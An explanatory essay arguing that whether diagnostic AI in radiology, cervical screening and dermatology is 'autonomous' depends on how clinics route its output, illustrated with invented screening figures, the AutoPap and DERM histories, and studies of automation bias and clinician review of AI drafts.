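# Autonomy in diagnostic AI as a property of the clinical workflow, not the algorithm

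## Diagnostic software and the people who read its output

Diagnostic software takes patient data, such as an image, and returns a finding, a score or a report. Hospitals and screening programmes use it on chest X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast), photographs of the retina and pictures of skin lesions. Manufacturers, regulators and doctors commonly describe the software as assistive, meaning that it helps a clinician, or autonomous, meaning that it works without one. Much of what these words describe depends on how the clinic uses the software.

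### From image to action

A family doctor who requests a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough is called the referring physician. A radiographer, who operates the X-ray machine, positions the patient and takes the picture. The machine sends the image to the hospital's archive, the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where it waits in a worklist, or reading queue. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, then reads it, which means opening it, comparing it with any older images and deciding what it shows. The radiologist writes down the findings and their probable meaning and signs the text, which makes it the report. The referring physician considers the report along with the cough and the patient's history and decides whether to prescribe an antibiotic, order a CT scan or send the patient home.

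The radiologist in this sequence may never meet the patient, and the referring physician may never look at the image, so they communicate through the report. The workflow is the whole sequence of steps, people and rules that turns a test into a clinical action, and it differs between specialties. A dermatologist can examine, diagnose and remove a mole in a single visit. Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells mammography software.

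Software can enter the workflow at several points. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, mentions first-reader, concurrent-reader, second-reader and triage modes. A first reader goes over the image before the radiologist does, a concurrent reader shows its output while the radiologist is reading, and a second reader shows its output only after the radiologist has read the image unaided. In triage mode, the software sorts the cases before anyone reads them.

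The output also needs a recipient, a person or system that has to act on it. According to Brady and colleagues, most current installations send the results only to the PACS, where both radiologists and referring physicians can open them. The societies have doubts about giving referring physicians this access, since they may know little about how accurate the software is. In most cases, the radiologist cannot correct the software's result in the PACS. A family doctor could therefore find a wrong result next to the radiologist's correct report, or possibly see it before there is any report.

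### What the software returns

The simplest output is a mark, such as a circle around a spot on the lung. The output can also be a score for how suspicious the spot or the whole image looks, or a category such as normal or abnormal, benign or malignant. Some newer programs write text, either a draft report for a clinician to edit and sign or a final report that goes out as it stands. The two reports can have identical wording and differ only in whether a clinician signs them.

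The software usually computes a score, say between 0 and 100, and compares it with an operating threshold, the score at which the output changes category. With a threshold of 50, an image that scores 49 is reported as normal and one that scores 51 as abnormal. The manufacturer may choose the threshold, or the deployer (the hospital, clinic or screening programme that uses the software) may. A different threshold sends different patients for further tests, even though the software analyses the images in the same way. A software update can also change who is sent for tests while the threshold stays the same. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast screening program whose update substantially changed the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests. The threshold needed recalibration before the new version could perform acceptably.

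Three quantities describe what a threshold does. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software labels abnormal. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it labels normal. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease, so it depends on who is tested, not on the software. The table applies these quantities to 1,000 people, using invented figures.

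| Setting | Threshold | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill people labelled abnormal | Healthy people labelled abnormal | People labelled normal | Ill people among those labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 50 | 2% | 90% | 90% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 884 | 2 |
| Screening | 30 | 2% | 95% | 80% | 19 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 785 | 1 |
| Specialist clinic | 50 | 20% | 90% | 90% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 740 | 20 |

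Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 finds one more ill person and raises 98 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed case is and who has to deal with the alarms. Moving the software from screening to the specialist clinic, with the threshold back at 50, changes how often its results are right. Fewer than one in six abnormal results are right in screening, compared with more than two in three in the clinic. A normal result is wrong once in 442 times in screening and once in 37 times in the clinic. How much harm these missed cases cause depends on whether anybody else looks at the images labelled normal.

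The arithmetic assumes that a program's sensitivity and specificity are the same in use as in testing, but they can differ substantially when the scanners, imaging protocols or patients differ. For this reason, Brady and colleagues would ideally have each site test a program on its own data before adopting it.

### CADe, CADx and CADt

Radiologists and regulators sort imaging software by its output, using abbreviations that begin with CAD, for "computer-aided" or "computer-assisted". The definitions below come from the medical device rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

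Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. US federal regulations (eCFR) define a CADe device as one that directs the clinician's attention to those parts. The definition excludes replacing the radiologist's review, performing triage and recommending a diagnosis.

CADx software is for diagnosis and characterises a finding. Its output can be the likelihood, type, severity or stage of a disease, or a recommended intervention. FDA guidance from 2022 describes an algorithm that marks nodules on a CT scan of the lungs and gives a probability of malignancy for each one. Without the probability, the algorithm would be CADe. The US rule on CADx for suspected cancer, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR), leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinical user. A further class, CADe/x,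 covers programs that both find and characterise.

CADt, for triage and notification, flags urgent cases for an early look by a clinician but doesn't mark a location within the image. Under the eCFR definition, it also "does not remove cases from a reading queue", so every image still gets its ordinary reading. One such product is Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, whose FDA clearance Innolitics reproduces. It flags chest X-rays that may show fluid (pleural effusion) or air (pneumothorax) around a lung. The flag appears on the workstation, but the software doesn't alert a specialist or reorder the queue.

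In *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the FDA applied these distinctions to three programs described by a commenter on a proposed rule. It classified the program that draws marks during the clinician's review as CADe. The program that gives a quantitative measure of disease risk was likely CADx, and the one that suggests an order for the worklist was likely CADt. The commenter had not described how any of the three analysed an image, and the agency did not need that information to classify them. A single pneumothorax detector could presumably produce a circle, a percentage or a flag, and so fall into any of the three classes.

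The FDA uses "triage" in two nearly opposite senses. The same 2022 guidance describes "computer-triage" devices as ones that reduce or eliminate some part of the care a clinician now provides, such as a program that picks out normal MRI scans so that no clinician has to read them. CADt, by contrast, leaves all of the reading to the clinician. The guidance goes back to 2012, which may explain the older usage.

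### Assistive, autonomous, and the human in the loop

In ordinary speech, an assistive tool helps a person do a job, while an autonomous tool does the job itself. Radiologists mostly use the terms this way. CADe and CADx are assistive because a radiologist still reads the image. An autonomous program, in Vara's words, reports a case "in place of a radiologist rather than alongside one".

A second vocabulary describes a human as in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave an early and clear version in the debate about weapons. It called a robot a human-in-the-loop weapon if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both while overseen by an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without human input.

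For hospitals, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, define four arrangements by how the output affects the workflow:

- In silent deployment the software runs on real patients and logs its output, and nobody who makes decisions sees it.
- With a human in the loop, a member of staff reviews the output and determines whether and how to use it.
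- With a human on the loop, the software starts an action without prior review, and staff check flagged or sampled cases afterwards.
- In an automated arrangement the software does the task at scale and passes certain cases to people under criteria settled beforehand.

One example from Poursoltan and colleagues is a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of deterioration. It can run silently while the hospital finds out how often it would raise an alert, or it can send alerts that a clinician reviews before ordering tests or treatment. Poursoltan and colleagues expect that a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement for many applications, and they do not treat the four arrangements as stages to progress through.

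Authors define the loop terms differently. A weapon operator who is "on the loop" can stop an attack under way, whereas hospital staff "on the loop" might not look at a case until after the software has acted. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a 2026 review, says that being "in the loop" requires qualified professionals to review the output, and correct it where necessary, before it influences care. The European Union's ethics guidelines, as restated in *Human Agency and Oversight*, require only a "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". A radiologist who could open every image but opens none would meet the European definition but not the review's. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review also from 2026, attributes the spread of such terms partly to the lack of any standard.

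"Assistive" and "autonomous" can describe either how a diagnostic program gets from image to answer or what people do with the answer. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes US doctors use to bill for their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies software for that purpose. It counts a program as autonomous at Level I even though a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation. The word "automatically" in the definition covers only the program's own work between input and output. A hospital that used such a program as described would have a human in the loop by the definition of Poursoltan and colleagues, so the same installation could accurately be called both autonomous and human-in-the-loop. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024), an article on European data protection law and automated medical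 decisions, gives two examples that show the same ambiguity. A program that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant is "assisting" when a health professional also looks at the image. A program that sorts images into positive and negative is "partially automated" when a professional sees only the borderline ones. Because both programs do the same kind of thing to an image, a clinic that began sending its dermatologist only the borderline lesions would move the skin program from the first class to the second without any change to the software.

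## Autonomy as a relation between software and workflow

Once the skin clinic sends its dermatologist only the borderline lesions, the software's output settles what happens to every other patient. The same can happen with other diagnostic programs, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. Whether a use is autonomous depends on what settles the patient's next step. If a qualified clinician examines the patient's data and decides before anyone acts on the result, the use is assistive. If the software's output settles the step before any qualified clinician has examined the data, the use is autonomous.
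2. The code does not fix what settles the next step. It fixes which output a given image produces. The clinic's staffing and rules determine whether anyone qualified looks at the image before the output takes effect.
3. Two clinics can therefore run identical code, one of them assistively and the other autonomously.

The "next step" is whatever happens to the patient because of the test, such as an all-clear letter, a referral or a biopsy.

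The first premise is partly a choice of definition. The conclusion doesn't follow if "autonomous" is used in the AMA's sense, which concerns only the program's own work, because that work is the same everywhere. The reason to define autonomy by the next step is that this step determines what happens to the software's mistakes. If a program labels a melanoma benign, a dermatologist who then examines the lesion may catch the mistake, but a clinic that acts on the label alone will send the patient home untreated.

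The second premise is a factual claim, and some products come close to being exceptions. A manufacturer could build in a screen that withholds the result until a clinician signs, and the code would then fix one step of the workflow. It still couldn't ensure that the person who signs has looked at the image. The code also does little to prevent autonomous use. A clinic could use a CADe program, which only draws marks, and treat any X-ray without marks as normal. The program would still run, although this use would be reckless and contrary to its intended purpose.

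A software supplier may be unable to tell how its customers use its product. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic tried to estimate how independently its AI models work, using records of the requests that customers' programs send to them. The company acknowledged that a model may appear in these records to act alone even though a person reviews its work later, out of the company's sight.

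### The unreviewed share

Many clinics will fall between the two extremes, with a clinician reviewing only some cases. The unreviewed share is the proportion of cases in which the software's output determines the next step without prior review. Review here means that a qualified person examines the underlying data and has the time and authority to change the result.

The unreviewed share means little unless we specify which decision it refers to. Suppose a hospital sends patients home at night whenever the software labels their chest X-ray normal, and a radiologist reads all the night's images the next morning. The unreviewed share is zero for the radiology report but 100% for the decision to send these patients home, because the radiologist reads the images too late to affect it. The morning reading may still limit the harm, because the hospital can call a patient back.

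The share also has to be given for each output category. In the skin clinic, it is 0% for borderline lesions and 100% for lesions that the software labels clearly benign or clearly malignant. If one lesion in ten is borderline, the overall share is 90%. That figure combines two different risks, since an unreviewed benign label can leave a cancer untreated and an unreviewed malignant label can lead to needless surgery. If the dermatologist also checked every malignant label, the overall share might fall only slightly, because most lesions are benign, but the second risk would almost disappear.

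### An invented screening programme

In this invented example, a breast screening programme examines 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. Its software labels 6,000 of the exams "clearly normal", but 2 of these show cancer. Two radiologists read each of the other 4,000 exams, and we assume for simplicity that they find all 58 cancers. The programme can handle the clearly normal exams in three ways. It can have two radiologists read these exams too, in which case they find both cancers. It can have one radiologist read them, who finds one of the two. Or it can have no one read them and send all-clear letters based on the software's output.

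| | Two readers for the "clearly normal" group | One reader | No reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software labels clearly normal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cancers that the programme misses | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Readings by radiologists | 20,000 | 14,000 | 8,000 |
| Unreviewed share for the all-clear, "clearly normal" group | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Unreviewed share for the all-clear, all exams | 0% | 0% | 60% |
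| Unreviewed share for the number of readers, all exams | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The software makes the same errors in every column. It labels 2 cancers clearly normal and does not give that label to 3,942 of the 9,940 healthy women. The columns differ in how many of these errors reach a patient.

With one reader, the programme misses a cancer even though a radiologist has looked at every exam. The unreviewed share measures who or what makes a decision, and a person can decide wrongly. A reader who sees the words "clearly normal" may also look less carefully. Researchers have studied this effect in experiments on over-reliance.

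The last row concerns the allocation of readers, a decision that is easy to overlook. When the programme gives some exams one reader and others two, the software's output determines how many people will read each exam before anyone has looked at it. The one-reader arrangement is therefore assistive for the all-clear but autonomous for the allocation of readers. This matters when the single reader misses a cancer that a second reader would have found.

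Even so, the no-reader arrangement is not necessarily the worst choice. Each reduction in reading saves 6,000 readings and leaves one more cancer undetected, but radiologists might find more cancers elsewhere with the time saved. Healthy women in the unread group also avoid the false alarms that human readers would have raised. Only real screening programmes can supply the figures needed to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

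The share of exams that no reader reviews also depends on the software. If the screening programme moved the operating threshold so that only 4,000 exams came out as clearly normal, the overall unreviewed share would fall from 60% to 40%, even though the rule about who reads what stayed the same. Different software or a different group of women could also change the share. Autonomy in this sense is a relation between the software and the workflow, so a figure for it applies to one piece of software in one clinic.

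### AutoPap before and after 1998

Laboratories that check cervical smears faced this question in the 1990s. In a Pap test, a cytotechnologist examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. In September 1995 the FDA approved the AutoPap 300 QC, a machine that automated part of this work. It was first used for quality control, rescreening slides that cytotechnologists had already identified as negative, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, a trade news item. A person had therefore examined every slide, so the unreviewed share of normal results was zero.

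In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap as a primary screener, meaning that it examines slides first. The approval statement, reproduced in the device database Beudamed, allows the machine to identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. The machine must also select at least 15% for a second manual review, and laboratories may not use it on slides they consider high-risk. Cytotechnologists screen the remaining 75%, as Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported at the time. The unreviewed share for a normal result was therefore 100% in the "no further review" category and at most 25% across all processed slides. It would have been lower across all of a laboratory's slides: if a tenth were high-risk or unprocessable, the maximum would be 22.5%.

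The machine's categories made such a calculation possible. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, a 2002 study, lists them: "no further review", "review" with a rank from 1 to 5, "process review" and "rerun". The study does not treat a slide marked for rerun as normal, so a processing failure does not clear the slide.

The manufacturer altered AutoPap's screening algorithm between the two approvals, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (2009), so AutoPap is not a clean example of identical code in two roles. The new role also required new evidence. Citeline reported that an FDA advisory panel rejected the first application in 1996 and that the company returned with prospective data from about 31,500 slides. But the new algorithm did not by itself make the use autonomous. A laboratory that installed it and kept screening every slide by hand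 would still have had an unreviewed share of zero.

### Earlier statements of the idea

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force reviewed the US military's unmanned vehicles for the Department of Defense. It objected to treating autonomy as "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation" and wanted designers to consider the vehicle together with its operators. During a mission, a computer may handle some functions while others require a person at the same moment, so the vehicle as a whole has no single degree of autonomy, just as the skin clinic has no single informative unreviewed share. The task force also found that troops often used the vehicles in ways the developers had not anticipated, as one would expect if design doesn't determine use.

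The task force was not entirely consistent. It first defined autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes an action automatic or self-governing, and it advised the military to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles. Both the definition and the advice make autonomy sound like something one can install. A later passage is closer to the argument above because it counts a capability as autonomous when people have delegated it to the machine.

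Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) developed the point in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, a commentary on the board's findings, so the two texts are not independent support for the idea. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could have done more by themselves, but a failure would have been so costly that NASA had a large team of engineers direct them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. People make both errors when they decide how much authority to give the machine.

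The more recent *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) considers a hypothetical AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by using other software. Its model, its tools and its request, to research the economic impact of generative AI, are all fixed, and only the user's role varies. The user may plan the work and call on the agent for help, or leave the planning to the agent and only watch. The agent's autonomy therefore changes while its abilities stay the same. The paper treats the choice between these arrangements as the developer's, but in medicine much of it falls to the deployer.

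Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, asks by default for permission before each action, but users can have it approve actions automatically. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users may bring different tasks, so experience may not explain the whole difference, but the same product evidently worked under quite different degrees of supervision.

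Medical researchers have mostly approached this question by studying what makes a tool useful. In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested prototypes of a chest X-ray program with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya. They concluded that developers have to adapt the program's functions, the conditions it detects, its threshold and its explanations to each setting. In *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool* (2021), heart-rhythm specialists said that a full schedule could affect how they acted on a program's prediction, so the same output might lead to different next steps depending on how busy they were. Both were small studies of tools in development, and neither was designed to measure who decides the next step.

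Such measurements are rare. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications and found workflow or process measures in only 13. Most published studies probably don't report enough for a reader to work out the unreviewed share.

### Capability and delegated authority

One could reply that the algorithm matters a great deal, because few programs are fit to work without a clinician. A program needs at least four properties for that:

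- Its output has to be complete enough for the decision. A program that detects only pneumothorax can be right about every collapsed lung and still give no information about a tumour in the same image.
- Its scores have to be calibrated, so that the stated probabilities match how often the disease occurs. In the invented programme, an exam in the clearly normal group has a 1 in 3,000 chance of showing cancer. If the true chance at a new site were 1 in 300, the group would contain 20 cancers. With no reader, all 20 women would get an all-clear.
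- It has to recognise unusable images. Zając and colleagues cite a real-world evaluation of a program for diabetic eye disease in which 21% of cases were ungradable.
- It has to be able to defer, which means passing a case to a person when it is uncertain.

All four belong to the software, and AutoPap's history suggests that regulators care about such properties, so autonomy may be at least partly a property of the algorithm. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) leans toward this view, grading AI systems partly by the range of tasks they can automate. But it adds that a system reaches higher levels of autonomy only when it receives less frequent or weaker outside direction.

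The reply conflates what a program can do with what people allow it to do. Hospitals already distinguish the two for their staff. At the sites that Zając and colleagues studied, a senior radiologist must usually approve a junior's report before other doctors receive it. A junior who reads as well as the senior still needs this approval, and the requirement ends on the day of promotion even though the radiologist's skill has not changed since the day before.

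Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same distinction to AI agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. The company first assesses what an agent is technically able to do. It then decides how much the agent may do, based on the risk, whether people can reverse its actions and who is accountable. The company rated one data engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately kept it at a lower level of permission.

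For Zheng and colleagues, capability sets an upper bound on permission. As advice this is sensible, but it doesn't describe what organisations are able to do. Their scheme would confine a pattern-recognition model to the lowest of five levels, where a person starts each task and corrects the errors. AutoPap was arguably such a model, and laboratories could report slides as normal on its output with nobody examining them. (Zheng and colleagues do allow that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which would cover a machine that only sorts slides.)

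A clinic can also delegate authority to a program that has none of the four properties. Suppose a clinic sends patients home whenever its pneumothorax detector finds nothing, including patients with tumours, which the detector doesn't look for. This use is as autonomous as a carefully tested screening programme, and it is a clear case of what Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. The four properties therefore bear on whether autonomous use is safe but don't determine whether a use is autonomous.

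Much of the objection still stands. A patient's safety depends far more on the program when nobody reads the images than when two radiologists do, so evidence adequate for assistive use may be inadequate for autonomous use. If a study shows that radiologists do well with a program, we still know little about how the program would do without them. The software can also limit the share of images that go unreviewed. If it rejects 21% of images as ungradable and the clinic has people examine those, that share cannot exceed 79%. The argument therefore does not imply that a clinic can make any program safe to use alone by rearranging its staff.

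### The clinician who never intervenes

The definitions are harder to apply to a radiologist who could overrule the software but never does. Suppose the radiologist has access to all 6,000 clearly normal exams and the authority to recall any of the women, but after a year has recalled none of them.

If the radiologist never opened the images, the software's output determined the all-clear and the use was autonomous. This holds even if the radiologist could have intervened, because no one examined the data. If the radiologist signed a list of results without looking at the images, or had two seconds for each, the review was nominal and the use was again autonomous. If the radiologist read every exam properly and agreed with the software each time, the use was assistive, even though the recall rate is the same as in the other two cases.

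If a radiologist never disagrees with the software, that is therefore weak evidence that the radiologist is not reviewing its output, at least where errors are rare. When one exam in 3,000 contains a cancer, a radiologist who reads 500 exams has about an 85% chance of seeing none. Over 30,000 exams, the expected number of cancers is ten. A radiologist who catches half of such cancers would have less than a 1% chance of catching none, so making no recalls by that point would be suspicious.

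Anthropic argues that effective oversight doesn't require a person to approve every action, only to be able to step in when it matters. Experienced users of its tool approved more actions automatically but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have been watching the tool and stepping in when something went wrong.

This works well for programming because a programmer can run the code and see it fail. Anthropic notes that checking an answer in medicine may take much more effort. In the screening programme, a woman with a missed cancer gets the same letter as everyone else, so nothing in it would prompt the radiologist to open her images. A radiologist on standby may still do useful work, such as checking a sample or stopping the software after a faulty update, but this is supervision of an autonomous use. The Defense Science Board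 considered supervision compatible with autonomy, since it held that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level.

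## Clinician review and what makes it real

For a use to be assistive, the clinician's review has to meet five conditions, and a workflow can fail any of them while still having a clinician's signature on every report:

- The clinician has access to the original data. Someone who sees only the words "benign, 97%" has nothing to check them against.
- The clinician is competent to reach a diagnosis without the software. At one English skin clinic, the dermatologist's diagnosis matched the biopsy in 61.6% of cases and the family doctor's in 22.5%, so a family doctor would be a much weaker check on a skin program.
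- The clinician has enough time to look.
- The clinician has the authority to overrule the software, and can do so without a penalty that makes it unrealistic.
- The review comes before anyone acts on the result.

Whether these conditions also satisfy the legal tests of human involvement is a separate question. Even when a workflow meets all five conditions, the software's output can influence what the clinician sees in the image. How much it does depends partly on whether the clinician looks at the image or the output first.

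### Reading with the answer in view

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on it in radiology, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks). They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

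These numbers don't measure how often clinicians go wrong in practice, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The comparison is also between good and bad suggestions, so part of the gap may come from the good ones helping clinicians.

A University of Nottingham team avoided the second problem by having readers work unaided as well. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms from 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the program missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the program. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

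False alarms did much less harm. In the 14 cases where the program marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers were experienced with mammograms but had little exposure to such software, so their habits might change with use. The test set also contained far more program errors than a clinic would see. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on a clinician to check "normal" results, because the clinician is there to catch missed cancers.

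Less experienced readers may also be vulnerable to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers gave 19 "unremarkable" ratings out of 30 without AI and 7 out of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times.

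The harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists were more accurate with a program than without it. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer, which is 0.2% of all assisted readings but 10% of those in which the program was wrong. The pathologists could be swayed by the program, but they were seldom misled because it was rarely wrong.

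### Reading first, and checking afterwards

A clinician who has to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output has at least searched the whole image once. This seems to reduce the bias but doesn't remove it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. These losses are smaller than the 32 points at Nottingham, but the images and readers were too different for a fair comparison.

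AI can also influence clinicians in subtler ways after they have recorded a first answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. Some had changed the BI-RADS category because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, as a second reader should. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

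Reading first takes as long as reading without software, so a hospital that bought the program to save time has a reason to prefer another order.

Software can check the clinician's work afterwards. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a program that compares each chest X-ray with the radiologist's finished report to look for omissions. Among 25,104 X-rays, it flagged misses that were confirmed and clinically relevant in 0.1%, or about 25. The program can't bias a reading that is already over, but its warning may arrive after the referring physician has acted on the report. By contrast, a clinician who checks the software afterwards, like the radiologist who reads the night's X-rays the next morning, is auditing software that was used autonomously.

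### Approving a draft

Radiologists who are given a draft report don't have to decide what to put in it, and they need a reason to change it. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists reviewed 756 chest X-rays with AI-written drafts, in seven batches. Their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds per X-ray, and the share of drafts they accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers, who thought this suggested growing confidence in the drafts. Such confidence can come from learning where a program is reliable, or simply from habit.

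Hospital records show the same ambiguity on a larger scale. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year, when each was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists still check the flags.

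Studies that measure the quality of the final report are more encouraging. Huang and colleagues at Northwestern University found that radiologists who used AI drafts in ordinary clinical work completed documentation faster while maintaining clinical quality, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025). Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes preliminary results that the software company Aidoc released for its own drafting program. Specialists rated reports on more than 20,000 cases without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of the CT reports written with the program and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

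Better reports are good for patients, but they don't show that a radiologist reviewed the drafts. If the drafts were accurate enough, radiologists could sign them unread and still get excellent ratings. Careful editing can even make a report worse. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), residents and medical students completed chest X-ray reports that an AI model had prefilled, and they were less accurate than the model alone.

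### When a signed report is in effect unreviewed

The value of a clinician's signature depends on what happens when the software is wrong. Suppose the software errs in a fraction *e* of cases and the clinician corrects a fraction *c* of those errors before anyone acts on the report. The software's error then reaches the patient in *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, which is 1.2% if *e* is 2% and *c* is 40%. Any new errors the clinician introduces add to this. As *c* approaches zero, a signed report is in effect unreviewed.

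Hospitals rarely know *c* because measuring it takes deliberate effort. A hospital could insert old cases with known software errors into the reading queue, or have a second clinician reread a sample without seeing the software's output. Logs of which images the radiologist opened, and for how long, are easier to collect. They can prove that a review was nominal, but they can't prove that it was real, since a radiologist may look at an image for half a minute and still see only what the draft mentions.

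*c* can also be low when clinicians make an honest attempt at review. The Nottingham readers looked at every image and could have recalled any of the women, so their use of the program was assistive by the definitions used here. They still missed 61% of the cancers that the program had missed. A hospital that finds a similar figure can change the order of reading or the training.

Explaining a model's output may not help clinicians much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians used a deliberately biased model. They were right in 61.7% of cases when they saw only its predictions and in 63.9% when they also saw an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

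### DERM with and without a second read

Some hospitals in England have removed a review step from skin cancer referral. They use DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a program from the British company Skin Analytics. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, and staff at a photography hub photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens. DERM then labels it as a type of cancer, a possible precursor or benign. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM gives it the more serious label.

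NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a report by the consultancy Edge Health, describes how hospitals handled these labels and what would change in autonomous use:

| | With a second read | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion labelled suspicious | A hospital dermatologist reviews the images | The same |
| Lesion labelled benign | A dermatologist, usually under contract to Skin Analytics, reviews the images and can see DERM's label | The patient goes home with advice on what to watch for |
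| Second reader disagrees with "benign" | A hospital dermatologist looks again and decides | Does not arise |
| Liability for a wrong all-clear | The dermatologist who decided, or the hospital | Skin Analytics' insurance |

The difference is almost entirely in the second row. DERM already had the certification it needed for autonomous use while dermatologists were still checking its benign labels. Version 3.0 obtained the British Class IIa mark in March 2022, according to NICE's *Regulatory information*. In February 2024, NHS England said that a program needs either that mark or the European Class III mark for autonomous use, as well as a suitable intended purpose. DERM met those requirements, but when Edge Health reported in July 2024, second readers were still reviewing the benign cases, and only one of the three hospital providers Edge Health interviewed was introducing an autonomous pathway.

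The European mark followed in February 2025. Skin Analytics announced in *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* that DERM could now clear patients "without requiring a doctor to check its work". The next month Chelsea and Westminster Hospital (2025), which had worked with DERM since 2022, said that it was discharging patients with benign lesions without review by its dermatology team. The new certificate widened where DERM could legally work alone, but British hospitals had been free for some time to choose whether to let it do so.

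DERM's algorithm doesn't update itself, but the company releases new versions. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, point out that the version changed partway through an early evaluation. Differences between results from different years may therefore reflect changes in both the workflow and the software.

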